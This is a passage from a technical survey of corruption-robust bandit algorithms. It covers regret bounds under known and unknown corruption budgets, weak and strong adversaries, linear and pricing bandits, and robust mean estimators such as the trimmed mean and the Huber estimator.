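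Running each learner with its full guess, θᵢ = 2^i, would restore the base learners' guarantees, but with the same sampling probabilities, the bound on clean regret would rise to order T^(3/4). The learner with a guess near T^(3/4) is used in about T^(3/4) rounds, and its regret bound is at least that large. With only a few arms, a single fixed guess of T^(3/4) has the same clean regret and withstands any budget up to that size, so the master would have no advantage over it.

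*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses COBE for an unknown budget only when the adversary is weak, and uses one fixed guess of the budget when the adversary is strong.

### Model selection against a strong adversary

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* applies general-purpose masters to the strong adversary. Its algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs copies of SE-WR-Stop with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with its full guess. As base learners it uses the version with regret √(KTC), which offered no real advantage when the budget was known. Here c, the factor in front of √T, is √(KC), and CORRAL squares it to give a regret of order

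KC√T.

The usual bound for a known budget, √(KT) + KC, can be written in this form only if c is of order C√K. Squaring that would give KC²√T.

With EXP3.P, a variant of Exp3 whose guarantee holds with high probability, the regret is instead of order

√(KC)·T^(2/3).

The exponent comes from forcing the master to use every base learner in at least a fraction p of the rounds, which adds about pT to the regret. The right learner's regret over its own rounds is √(KCpT), and scaling this up by 1/p gives √(KCT/p). With p = T^(−1/3), the two terms are T^(2/3) and √(KC)·T^(2/3). (The printed theorem assigns each bound to the wrong master, but the lemma before it gives CORRAL the squared factor.)

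The proof doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to which learner the master draws. It could shift the estimated total of a learner with probability p by C/p, which is C·T^(1/3) for this choice of p. This shift is smaller than the bound √(KC)·T^(2/3) whenever that bound is below T, so the EXP3.P result appears to hold against such an adversary too.

Neither bound improves on a suitable fixed guess. On the news site with C = 100, KC√T is 200,000 and √(KC)·T^(2/3) is about 141,000, while the fixed guess of 707 discussed earlier gives 1,400. A guess of T^(2/3)/K = 5,000 gives regret of order 10,000 for every budget up to 5,000. At a budget of 5,000, √(KC)·T^(2/3) reaches T.

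Neither bound explains why model selection did well at a budget of 9,000 in the simulations described earlier. With 10 arms and 200,000 rounds, even √(KC)·T^(2/3) exceeds T once C passes about 340.

### Unknown misspecification

A model can also be wrong without any adversary. Suppose every action's mean reward differs from a linear formula by at most ε. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use model selection over guesses of ε. Their regret is of order

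d√T + ε√d·T,

up to logarithms, without knowing ε.

The impossibility theorem for strong adversaries doesn't rule this out. The attack in its proof changes at most 2R rewards by 1 each, where R is the clean regret. Its largest error is therefore ε = 1, and a bound with the term εT then allows linear regret.

If no error exceeds ε, corruption can shift the average of any number of rewards by at most ε, beyond the usual sampling error. This limit is the same for an arm played 20 times as for one played 20,000 times, so low clean regret no longer makes the learner easy to attack. On the news site, 1,000 units of corruption spread evenly over a million visitors correspond to ε = 0.001 and can't hide a gap of 0.1. An attacker who concentrates the same 1,000 units on headline A's first showings has many times the budget needed to hide that gap from UCB1.

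A per-round limit also makes model selection easier. If misspecification is at most ε per round, a base learner that runs in a tenth of the T rounds faces at most a tenth of the total εT, whether the master chooses those rounds at random or by a fixed rule. Regret balancing had therefore already worked for misspecification, but Wei and colleagues considered it unclear whether it could handle an adversary that chooses which rounds to corrupt.

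Wei and colleagues also use the square-root measure mentioned earlier, √(T Σ cₜ²). An additive bound in this measure is possible only if cₜ is the corruption of the most corrupted action in each round. If cₜ includes only the corruption of the played action, the measure equals √(2RT) for the attack in the impossibility proof. When R is √T, this is of order T^(3/4), although the attack causes linear regret.

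### Limits and extensions

Choosing among base learners can increase regret even without corruption. In *The Pareto Frontier of Model Selection for General Contextual Bandits*, Marinov and Zimmert (2021) study base learners that search nested policy classes. A small class is quicker to search but may not contain the best policy. They prove that no master can match the best single-class guarantee for all the classes at once, and determine the possible trade-offs up to logarithmic factors. COBE's task is easier because all its base learners look for the same best arm, and the weak adversary's corruption is diluted for the learners that COBE rarely uses.

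Wei and colleagues developed COBE mainly for reinforcement learning, where an action also affects which state the learner faces next. In this setting, an adversary can corrupt the transitions as well as the rewards. With finitely many states and actions, COBE has regret of order √T + C∞ without being given the budget, where T is now the number of episodes. Earlier bounds for this problem had a term in C∞² or multiplied a power of the budget by a power of T.

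The same method works with large state spaces if a suitable base learner exists. Ye and colleagues extend the confidence weights of CW-OFUL to nonlinear models, and their algorithm is efficient whenever the weighted regression is. Used inside COBE for linear models with H steps per episode, it has regret of order

d^(1.5)H√T + dHC∞.

The corresponding bound with Wei and colleagues' own base learner is d^(4.5)H√T + d⁴HC∞. Both terms are larger by a factor of d³, which is 1,000 when d = 10.

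## Are linear bandits really harder than finite-armed ones?

This literature is often summarized as showing that an unknown corruption budget C does not increase regret in finite-armed bandits but adds a quadratic term in linear ones, a contrast based on two results that assume different adversaries. Against a weak adversary, the finite-armed algorithm of Gupta and colleagues has a corruption term linear in C, even though it does not know C. Against a strong adversary, the linear algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues incurs an extra C² term when it does not know C. Bogunovic and colleagues point out this difference in adversaries, which means the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward structure.

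The table separates the two. It gives the best regret bounds discussed so far, up to constants and logarithms.

| Bandit | Budget | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| K arms | known | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + KC |
| K arms | unknown | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + KC² |
| Linear | known | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + dC |
| Linear | unknown | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + C² |

Under the weak adversary, not knowing the budget costs at most logarithmic factors in either kind of bandit. Under the strong adversary, the quadratic term appears in both. So the order of moves determines whether there is a large price, and linear structure only changes the factors of K and d. (The terms KC² and C² differ because the two algorithms use different guesses, √(T/K) and √T.)

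Results for the two cases missing from the original comparison came later. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives the result for finite arms and a strong adversary. Liu and colleagues obtain the result for linear bandits and a weak adversary by using their own elimination algorithm as the base learner in COBE, the model-selection method described above.

A 2019 result already hinted that linearity was not what made the corruption term quadratic. Li and colleagues studied linear rewards on a polytope under a weak adversary. Bogunovic and colleagues calculate that a gap-independent version of that result would at best have regret of order T^(2/3) + √(C∞T), though the conversion would face other obstacles. With a budget of 10,000 and a million rounds, this is about 110,000, whereas C² reaches T at a budget of only 1,000.

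### Where the dimension enters

The factors √d and d both come from how far one false reward can spread through a regression. In each epoch of m rounds, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues draws actions from an experimental design p and estimates θ by

(mG)⁻¹ Σₜ aₜrₜ, where G = Σₐ p(a)aaᵀ.

One unit of corruption on a play of action a moves the estimated reward of action b by bᵀG⁻¹a/m. The design keeps this influence to at most d/m, and its root mean square over the random draws to at most √d/m.

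A strong adversary can save its budget for the draws with the most influence, so the error it causes can reach dC/m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so the corruption has only average influence and causes an error of at most √d·C∞/m. Over an epoch of m rounds, these errors produce regret of order dC and √d·C∞, respectively.

Suppose the d actions are perpendicular and the learner plays each equally often over m rounds. Each play of an action b has influence d/m on the estimate for b, and plays of other actions have none. A strong adversary can confine its corruption to plays of b, so each unit of its budget moves the estimate by d/m, which includes the full factor of d. For a weak adversary, b comes up only once in d rounds, so each unit moves the estimate by 1/m on average. This is an ordinary finite-armed bandit, which is why its weak-adversary bound has no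 factor of K.

Now let d = 100 and let the actions be all the vectors whose coordinates are 0.1 or −0.1, again drawn equally often. The influence of a on b is the number of coordinates where their signs agree minus the number where they differ, divided by m. For a random a, this difference is typically about 8 or 10 in size. A weak adversary trying to damage b's estimate can plan a corruption for every action, with the sign chosen to match its influence, so no draw wastes its budget. Because actions share features, the learner uses each reward to estimate many actions, and a false reward damages all those estimates. This leads to the factor √d, and Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound from work on misspecified linear models which shows that the factor is unavoidable in general.

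Seeing the action first thus lets the adversary increase the corruption term by a factor of K in a finite-armed bandit, but only √d in a linear one. Suppose the news site has 100 headlines and knows that the corruption budget is 100. Ignoring constants, the corruption term is 100 against a weak adversary and 10,000 against a strong one. If four known features determine the click rates of all 100 headlines, the terms become 200 and 400, respectively. Linear structure reduces the loss against the strong adversary because the site has to protect only four estimates instead of 100.

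Bogunovic and colleagues prove the lower bound of dC with exactly d actions, so it doesn't depend on shared features. The corresponding lower bound for finite-armed bandits is KC.

The √d bound also requires random draws, because a weak adversary can predict a fixed schedule and then do as much damage as a strong one. Liu and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm can still achieve a factor of √d if corruption is measured by √(T Σₜ εₜ(aₜ)²). This measure equals the ordinary total when the corruption is the same size in every round. But if 100 rounds in a million are each corrupted by 1, the ordinary total is 100 and this measure is 10,000, so √d times this measure is smaller than d times the ordinary total only when d exceeds 10,000.

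### Action sets that change

The √d bound assumes that the same actions are available in every round, because the learner draws from one design for a whole epoch. If the available actions change every round, the best upper bound that Liu and colleagues could cite in 2024 was d√T + dC∞, from CW-OFUL. The lower bound was d√T + √d·C∞, and they left the gap between the two open.

CW-OFUL cannot close this gap because it is optimistic and deterministic, so a weak adversary that knows the available actions can predict which one the algorithm will play. Any improvement would need a randomised algorithm that limits the influence of each observation without information about which actions will come next.

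This open problem is about how regret depends on the dimension, not about the extra regret from not knowing the corruption budget. With CW-OFUL as its base learner, COBE already achieves regret of d√T + dC∞ on changing action sets without knowing C∞, and this bound has no quadratic term.

### Diverse contexts

Linear structure can even remove the quadratic term under a strong adversary. If the feature vectors vary enough from round to round, the greedy algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues has regret of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, up to logarithmic factors, without being given C.

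Each feature vector, or context, is an arbitrary mean vector plus a random perturbation. The greedy algorithm plays only contexts with high estimated reward, so the contexts must remain varied after this selection. The condition therefore applies to contexts whose perturbation has raised their estimated reward above a threshold. For any estimate of θ and any threshold within a stated range, the component of these contexts in every direction must have a mean square of at least λ₀.

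After t rounds, the regression then has information of order λ₀t in every direction, and a corruption budget of C can move the estimate of θ by at most about C/(λ₀t). This resembles the error of C/n in the average of an ordinary arm pulled n times, except that here every round adds to the count for every action. Summing this error over T rounds gives a regret of order C log T / λ₀.

The attack in the impossibility theorem requires little corruption because the learner rarely plays the hidden arm. With diverse contexts, every round provides evidence about θ. To keep the estimate wrong by a fixed amount until round t, the adversary must inject about λ₀t of corruption. For fixed λ₀, it therefore needs a budget proportional to T to cause linear regret.

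The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the contexts have length at most 1 and so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d. The corruption term in the bound is therefore at least of order dC, as for a learner that knows the budget, and the clean term is at least of order d√(dT), which is √d times the usual benchmark. Small perturbations make both terms much larger. If each coordinate's perturbation is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, λ₀ is at most 0.01, and the bound is at least 100 times √(dT) + C.

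Real data may be diverse without added noise. Bogunovic and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm, LinUCB and Thompson sampling on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They ran 10 trials of 20,000 rounds, each with one randomly chosen user, and offered 30 of the 1,682 films in each round. With a corruption budget of 150, all three algorithms recovered from the attacks. But the researchers do not claim these attacks were the best possible, and they warn that stronger ones might still cause linear regret.

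### Errors that shrink near the best action

A second exception occurs when the reward formula is least accurate for bad actions. Liu and colleagues consider rewards that differ from a linear formula by at most ρ times the action's gap. For example, a company might model its best products carefully and its poor ones roughly.

The total error on the actions played is then at most ρ times the regret. Suppose the learner runs a known-budget algorithm with a guess of √T. As long as the total error stays below √T, regret is of order d√T, so the error is at most of order ρd√T. If ρ is smaller than about 1/d, the error stays below √T and the guess remains valid, so the learner doesn't need to know C or ρ.

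The best action has a gap of zero, so its reward must fit the formula exactly. This rules out the attack in the impossibility proof, which hides the best action. Liu and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d, and prove that sublinear regret is impossible when ρ is much larger than that.

### Curved and continuous rewards

A click probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so it is not linear in the features. A generalised linear bandit models it by passing ⟨θ, a⟩ through a known curve, such as the logistic function. For changing action sets and a strong adversary, Kim and colleagues prove a corruption term of order dκC when the learner knows C. Here κ is the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. If an arm has a 1% click rate, the logistic curve's slope at that point is about 0.01, so κ is at least 100.

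Kim and colleagues give an example with two arms, one with a click rate of 50% and the other with a rate of order 1/κ. If the lower rate is 1%, an adversary with a budget of 100 can hide every click on that arm for about 10,000 plays. This makes the arm look even worse than it is, yet it harms their algorithm. The zeros push the algorithm's estimate to a flatter part of the curve, where it counts each observation as providing little information. Its confidence region therefore still includes parameters that would make the arm good, and because the algorithm is optimistic, it keeps choosing that arm. Each such play loses about half a click on average. They prove a general lower bound of only dC and leave open whether another algorithm could avoid κ.

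Continuous arms change the known-budget rate more drastically. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) studies problems where the expected rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them, such as profit as a function of price. The zooming dimension z describes how many distinct regions contain nearly optimal arms. Covering the arms whose expected reward is within r of the best takes about r^(−z) balls of radius proportional to r.

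The finite-armed analysis explains the result. To reject a region with a gap of r, the learner needs about C/r plays, which cost C in regret. Doing this for r^(−z) regions costs C·r^(−z), while ignoring all differences smaller than r costs up to rT. Balancing the two gives

C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1)).

Kang and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can force regret of this order even when the learner knows C. For z = 1 this regret is √(CT), which rules out any bound of the form "clean regret plus a constant times C".

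The bounds still depend on whether the adversary is weak or strong. Suppose that z is 1 and that covering the whole space is equally hard. With a million rounds and a budget of 10,000, the known-budget bound against a strong adversary is about 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. For an unknown budget, Kang and colleagues' algorithm for the weak adversary has a bound of C∞^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or about 215,000, which reaches T only when the budget reaches T. Their CORRAL-based algorithm for the strong adversary has an expected-regret bound of √C·T^(2/3), which already equals T. They also extend the impossibility theorem to this setting, where a budget of the order of the clean regret, here T^(2/3), can cause linear regret.

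Kernel bandits replace the linear formula with a smooth function from a much larger class. According to Bogunovic and colleagues, a 2020 algorithm for this setting multiplied the clean regret by a factor depending on C, even when the budget was known. They found an additive bound only for the linear case. The kernel class includes linear functions, so the impossibility theorem also applies to any kernel algorithm that must handle them.

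### When an adversary also chooses the true rewards

In an adversarial linear bandit, θ may change in every round. Corruption still adds something that a changing θ can't account for, because it can depend on the action drawn and need not be linear in the features, and because regret is still measured on the true rewards.

Liu and colleagues obtained a regret bound of d√T + √d·C∞ against the weak adversary, the same as with a fixed θ. Their bound against the strong adversary was √(d³T) + dC, whose first term is √d times larger than d√T. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* removed this extra factor of √d in October 2026.

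Its algorithm gives each action i a radius rᵢ that never shrinks, and uses an estimator in which a unit of corruption moves the action's estimated reward by at most 3rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew. The total error is then at most 3C times the final radius. The rule for choosing probabilities includes a bonus proportional to the radius, which cancels this error, but the learner must know C to set the size of the bonus. For a general action set, the method needs a list of actions whose length grows exponentially with d, so there is still no efficient algorithm with the same rate.

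With this result, the known-budget entries in the table hold for adversarial rewards too, and the unknown-budget entries follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues (2024) extended COBE's method to adversarial rewards, so under the weak adversary an unknown budget again increases regret by only a logarithmic factor. Under the strong adversary, the impossibility theorem still applies because a fixed θ is a special case of adversarial rewards. Fixing the budget guess at √T again gives d√T + C².

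## Small prices that remain under the weak adversary

Under the weak adversary, the best upper bounds for known and unknown budgets agree up to logarithms. If the regret bound must hold with high probability, not knowing the budget makes one of those logarithms unavoidable. The proof comes from a pricing problem.

### Testing a higher price

In the earlier pricing example, a seller learned only whether each item sold, and an adversary could falsify up to C of these results. Now suppose every buyer values the item at the same amount v, which is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the seller, and buys if the price is at most v. A price slightly below v loses almost nothing, but a price slightly above it loses the whole sale. The adversary is weak because it must choose which rounds to falsify before the seller draws a price.

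For a seller that knows C, Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, achieve regret of order C + log T with a backtracking binary search. Before halving an interval, the seller posts both of its ends as prices. A refusal at the lower end or a sale at the upper end contradicts the interval, and the search returns to the previous one. Once an interval has length at most 1/T, the seller repeats this check. A wrong interval can pass only if the adversary falsifies a result, so an interval that has passed C + 1 times must be right. From then on, the seller posts that interval's lower end.

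A seller that doesn't know C can't tell when it has checked enough. If the interval lies below v, its lower end keeps selling at too low a price, and only the upper end would reveal the mistake. If the interval is right, posting the upper end usually loses a sale. The algorithm of Kalupahana and colleagues therefore posts the upper end with a probability of about 4 ln(T/δ)/s, where s counts how long it has stayed with that interval. These probabilities add up to order log T · log(T/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

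C + log T · log(T/δ),

which is C + log² T for δ = 1/T.

Kalupahana and colleagues left open whether the second logarithm is necessary. Castiglioni and Stradi (2026) prove that it is in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*. An algorithm that is not given C cannot guarantee regret of O(C) + o(log² T) with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C, where o(log² T) is any term that grows more slowly than log² T.

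### Hiding the tests by guesswork

As in the earlier pricing example, the proof compares a clean problem with v = 1/2 and a corrupted one with v = 1. Only a price above 1/2, which we call a test, can distinguish them. Every test loses 1/2 in the clean problem.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most aC + b log² T, where b is a small constant that depends on a.

1. In the clean problem, the guarantee allows at most 2b log² T tests.
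2. Divide the run into intervals that each stretch from round s + 1 to round Ks, where K is a constant of at least 4a + 5. There are on the order of log T such intervals, so some interval contains at most log T / (2 log 2K) tests with probability about one half.
3. In the corrupted problem, the adversary falsifies the first s rounds and another s rounds chosen at random from that interval. In these rounds it reports no sale at any price above 1/2. Its budget is C = 2s.
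4. If the random rounds happen to cover every test in the interval, the seller sees exactly what it would have seen in the clean problem. It keeps posting low prices until round Ks and loses at least 1/2 each time.
5. The random rounds cover all the tests with probability at least 1/√T. Together with step 2, the attack succeeds with probability of about 1/(2√T), far more than the 1/T that the guarantee allows.

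For a = 1 and K = 9, a successful attack costs the seller at least 3.75s, while the guarantee allows at most 3s.

A strong adversary could wait for each test and hide it with one unit of corruption. The weak adversary fixes all its attacks before the first round and never sees a price, so it has to guess when the tests will happen. It usually guesses wrong, but a guarantee that may fail with probability at most 1/T must also hold in most of the cases where it guesses right. As in the impossibility theorem for strong adversaries, the comparison no longer holds if the seller knows C.

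The result is about growth rates. For a = 1, b is about 0.005, so b log² T is only about 1 at a million rounds. (Castiglioni and Stradi disclose that they used generative AI for the construction in this proof, and that they verified the arguments themselves.)

They also study items whose value depends linearly on d known features. With a known budget, their regret is of order dC + d² log T, even if the adversary sees the price before deciding whether to attack. With an unknown budget and a weak adversary, the bound gains a term of d log T · log(T/δ). For δ = 1/T, this term doesn't change the order of the bound once d exceeds log T, which is about 14 at a million rounds. Neither algorithm is practical for large d, because the running time per round grows like T^d.

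### The second logarithm buys certainty

The lower bound doesn't apply to expected regret, because an attack that succeeds with probability near 1/√T may add almost nothing to the average.

Suppose a seller chooses only between the prices 1/2 and 1, and tests the higher price with probability 2/t in round t. If v = 1/2, it makes about 28 tests in a million rounds and loses about 14. If v = 1 and the adversary falsifies the first C rounds, the probability that the seller has made no honest test by round t is about (C/t)². On average, the seller keeps the low price for about C rounds after the attack ends, so it loses 1/2 in each of about 2C rounds, or about C in total. Its expected regret under this attack is of order C + log T, even though it doesn't know C.

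However, the seller's mistake lasts until round 9C with probability 1/81. To reduce this probability to one in a million, the seller must test in round t with probability about 6.3/t, or about 87 tests in total. In general, the numerator must grow like log T, and summing over all rounds adds another factor of log T, so the number of tests grows like log² T.

This calculation covers one attack on a simplified problem. Neither pricing paper bounds expected regret separately, but their high-probability bounds imply an expected regret of order C + log² T for a single item. Whether log T can replace log² T in the expected regret for pricing remains open.

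### The same argument for two arms

Castiglioni and Stradi state their theorem only for pricing, but their proof appears to carry over to ordinary bandits without change. The bandit version uses the two problems from the impossibility proof, except that arm 1 always gives 1/2. A falsified round changes arm 2's reward from 1 to 0 and adds 1 to C∞. Playing arm 2 corresponds to testing a high price in the pricing proof.

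On this reading, a learner that doesn't know the budget cannot guarantee regret of C∞ + o(log² T) with probability 1 − 1/T, even with two arms and a gap of 1/2. If the learner knows the budget, elimination with widened intervals guarantees C∞ + log T with the same probability. The second factor of log T in BARBAR's high-probability bound would then be unavoidable. This is consistent with Tsallis-INF's bound, which has only one factor of log T but is on expected regret.

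The lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues described earlier has the same threshold, log² T. It concerns the expected positive part of regret, which counts a run with negative regret as zero, so lucky runs can't offset bad ones. But the regret it forces is consistent with an upper bound that has a term of order C∞, whereas the pricing construction forces regret above any chosen multiple of the corruption.

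### How small the square-root term can be

When regret is measured on corrupted rewards, an algorithm can have a corruption term of order √C∞. Ito proves that this order is the best possible for the expert problem, in which the learner sees the losses of all N actions, and nearly the best possible for finite-armed bandits.

In Ito's construction, the adversary makes the best action look only slightly better than the others. It leaves some gap because, if the actions looked equal, the learner would lose nothing on the corrupted rewards by choosing wrongly. Removing most of a gap Δ uses at most Δ of the corruption budget per round, so the adversary can do this for n = C∞/Δ rounds. The remaining gap is just too small to detect in that time.

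With N experts, this smaller gap is about √(log N / n). The learner's regret over the n rounds is then of order √(n log N), which equals

√(C∞ log N / Δ).

This matches the upper bound up to a constant. With K arms, the smaller gap is about √(K/n) and the regret is of order √(KC∞/Δ).

On the news site, a budget of 10,000 lets the adversary act over 100,000 visitors. It hides enough clicks to lower headline A's apparent click rate from 60% to about 50.4%. Ignoring constants, the site's regret on corrupted clicks is about 450, compared with Tsallis-INF's bound of roughly 1,300.

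For bandits, the upper bound has a factor of log T beside K/Δ and a factor of √(log T) in the corruption term, and the lower bound has neither. Ito conjectures that the upper bound is right, and that a better lower bound would follow from considering only algorithms whose clean regret grows more slowly than every power of T. According to Ito, *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm* has already replaced log T in the corruption term with a logarithm that shrinks as corruption increases. On the news site with the same budget, this logarithm is about 2.3 instead of 13.8, which lowers the corruption term from 1,175 to about 480.

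Ito's lower bounds hold even for a learner that knows C∞, because their construction doesn't require the budget to be unknown. They therefore reflect the regret caused by corruption itself. In the expert problem, an algorithm that doesn't know the budget matches these bounds, so not knowing it raises the best achievable regret by at most a constant factor.

### When easy learning doesn't mean cheap corruption

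Ito asked whether the pattern R + √(C∞R), where R is the clean regret, extends to linear bandits. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) shows that it does not if R is the best possible clean rate for each individual problem.

That rate is c* log T, where c* measures the cheapest way to gather enough information to rule out every inferior action. Formally, suppose the learner plays action a in proportion to n(a), and let H = Σ n(a)aaᵀ. Then c* is the smallest possible value of Σ n(a)Δ(a) such that

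aᵀH⁻¹a ≤ Δ(a)²/2

for every inferior action a. Plays of the best action are free because its gap is zero. If they also provide information about other actions, c* can be much smaller than 1/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap.

Zhao and Tan use three actions in two dimensions: (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Actions incur losses, so lower is better. The parameter θ is either (Δ/2, 1/2) or (−Δ/2, 1/2), so one of the first two actions is best and the other is worse by Δ. These two actions point in opposite directions, so they measure the first coordinate of θ equally well, and the learner can confirm that it has the right one by continuing to play it. The only regret it must incur comes from testing the third action, which gives c* = 4/(1 + Δ). This stays below 4 however small the gap is.

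Corruption removes this advantage. For n rounds, the adversary shrinks the first coordinate from ±Δ/2 to ±1/(8√n), which is too small for the learner to determine its sign. This uses less than nΔ/2 units and forces regret of at least √n/16 in one of the two problems. With n near 2C∞/Δ, or T if that is smaller, every algorithm has regret of at least

(1/16) · min(√T, √(C∞/Δ)),

provided that C∞ is at least 1/Δ and T at least 1/Δ². With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 raises c* only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it makes the lower bound ten times larger. In an even simpler example, with the two actions 1 and −1, c* is zero and the same lower bound holds. A corruption term of order √(c*C∞) is therefore impossible in general.

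Zhao and Tan's own algorithm doesn't know the budget and has regret of order

c* log K · log T + √(C∞ d log K) · Δ^(−129/256),

plus a term that doesn't depend on T or C∞. The lower bound has Δ^(−128/256), so the unmatched factor is Δ^(−1/256), which is less than 3% at a gap of 0.001. The example has only three actions in two dimensions, so it doesn't show whether the factor √(d log K) is necessary. The constants are a greater obstacle in practice. In the proof, the one multiplying c* log T is above 16 million.

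Again, the lower bound applies even if the learner knows the budget. The √(C∞/Δ) term also makes no difference to the order of regret on true rewards, where a loss of order C∞ is unavoidable, because C∞ must be at least 1/Δ and so √(C∞/Δ) is never larger than C∞.

With infinitely many actions, the answer depends on how the gap shrinks near the best action. Zhao and Tan call a problem sharp if an action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. For sharp problems, a second algorithm has a corruption term of order √C∞ · log C∞, with a coefficient that depends on the problem. They leave the factor log C∞ unmatched. A disc is not sharp, because moving a small distance r along its edge from the best action changes the reward by only about r². For one problem in the plane that isn't sharp, they prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order

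min(C∞^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)).

When C∞ is √T, this is C∞^(2/3). With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, it is 100, ignoring constants, while √C∞ is about 32.

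## Robust averages inside index policies

So far, the adversary has had a fixed limit on total corruption. A second line of work instead limits the share of rewards that are corrupted. In Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each observation comes from the intended distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary one with probability ε. The corrupted values can be of any size. Bandit algorithms for this setting usually keep an index like UCB's but replace the ordinary average with a robust one, which a few extreme values can't change much.

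### A share instead of a total

With ε = 1%, about 10,000 of a million rewards are false. If each is off by 1, the total corruption C is about 10,000, well above the roughly 1,000 at which a learner with clean regret of order √T can fail. The problem is still manageable because the false rewards are spread out, so an arm with 100 plays has only about one. If none is off by more than 1, they shift an arm's average by at most about ε however often the learner plays it, as the small per-round errors of a misspecified model do.

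For clicks, ordinary algorithms therefore cope with a small ε, provided the gap is clearly larger. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek point out in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) that this depends on rewards lying between 0 and 1. Contamination can move the mean by up to ε times the range of rewards, and if the range is unlimited, the contaminated distribution may not have a mean. If the news site measures reading time and accepts any value up to 600 minutes, false readings in 1% of visits can shift a headline's average by six minutes, which is longer than most people spend on a story.

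Even with unlimited data, the learner can only narrow an arm's mean down to a range. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, call such a mean partially identifiable. On the news site, where the headlines have click rates of 60% and 50%, an adversary that sees the results before choosing which to falsify can make both rates 55% by changing 5% of each headline's results. An adversary that replaces results without seeing them needs a corruption rate ε of about 9.1% to make the rates equal. Seeing the results first lowers the required rate by less than a factor of two, a much smaller advantage than it gave under a total budget.

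### Ten readings, one of them false

Suppose ten readers spend 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 minutes on a story, for an average of 5. A bot then turns one of the 5s into 95, and the average rises to 14. The usual robust alternatives give much better answers:

- The **median** is the middle value, or the average of the middle two. It is still 5.
- The **trimmed mean** drops a share α of the readings at each end and averages the rest. With α = 10% it drops the 3 and the 95, which gives 5.25.
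- The **shorth mean** averages the readings in the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of them. With α = 10% that interval runs from 3 to 7, and the answer is 5.
- The **Huber estimator** is the value θ at which the differences xᵢ − θ add up to zero, after any difference larger than β has been cut to β (and any below −β raised to −β). With β = 3 it is 5.33.

As the setting β shrinks toward zero, the Huber estimator approaches the median of these readings, and when β is 81 or more, it equals their ordinary average, 14.

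Catoni (2012) showed that β of about σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation, works well for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but genuine. This choice is unsafe when some values are false, because β grows with the sample. If one reading in ten is always 95, a Huber estimator with this β gives 5.4 from ten readings, 6.2 from 100 and 8.8 from 1,000. Beyond about 5,500 readings, it equals the average. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, therefore keep β fixed as the sample grows. In their simulations, two bandit algorithms designed for heavy tails had linear regret as soon as contamination was added.

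### The bias term

To use a robust average in UCB, the learner needs a confidence radius for it. The radius has a part for chance, which shrinks like 1/√n, and a bias term b for contamination, which does not shrink. The index becomes

robust average + √(2 ln t / n) + b,

where the exact form of the chance term depends on the estimator.

The earlier argument for UCB1 shows what b does to the regret. If the learner plays an inferior arm with gap Δ, that arm's index must be at least the best arm's true mean. This requires 2√(2 ln T / n) + 2b ≥ Δ, so the learner stops playing the arm after at most about

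8 ln T / (Δ − 2b)²

plays. If b is a quarter of the gap, this is four times the usual number. If b is half the gap or more, the argument gives no bound.

Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, omit the bias term b from their printed index but keep it in the proof. This is harmless when b is the same for every arm, because adding it to every index doesn't change their order. The term then affects which gaps the theorem covers, but not what the learner does.

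### Trimmed means against a strong adversary

Niss and Tewari give their adversary a great deal of freedom. It sees every action and all past and future rewards, and it can report any number. But at every moment, at most a share ε of the rewards from each arm may be false. Their algorithm, crUCB, uses a trimmed or shorth mean with α ≥ ε. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the trimmed mean is within

σ/(1 − 2α) · (√(4 log t / n) + 4α√(6 log t))

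of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 4/t².

The second term comes from honest rewards that are removed and false ones that survive trimming. A false reward survives only if it lies within the range of the honest ones, and with high probability no honest reward is further than σ√(6 log t) from the mean. The adversary removes a share ε of honest rewards, trimming removes up to 2α more, and up to ε false ones survive. These shares add up to at most 4α.

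If α is small enough relative to the smallest gap, the regret is of order σ√(KT log T), as for UCB1 on clean data. For larger α below 1/4, the regret gains a term of order ασT/(1 − 4α), up to logarithms. The condition for the first bound is strict:

α ≤ Δ / (4(Δ + 4σ√(6 log T))).

Niss and Tewari had educational uses in mind, such as choosing among explanations of a maths problem by asking people to rate them. Their simulations have five arms, 1,000 rounds and ratings from 0 to 10, with a mean of 9 for the best arm and 8 for the others. The condition allows at most about 0.7% contamination in these simulations, but they tested 5% and 10%. Over 10 runs, contamination hardly affected crUCB, while Tsallis-INF, the best of the algorithms designed for adversarial rewards, got worse as contamination increased.

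This is encouraging, but the test is mild. Even if an adversary replaces 5% of each arm's rewards, reporting 0 for the best arm and 10 for the others, the best arm still has the higher average, at about 8.55 versus 8.1.

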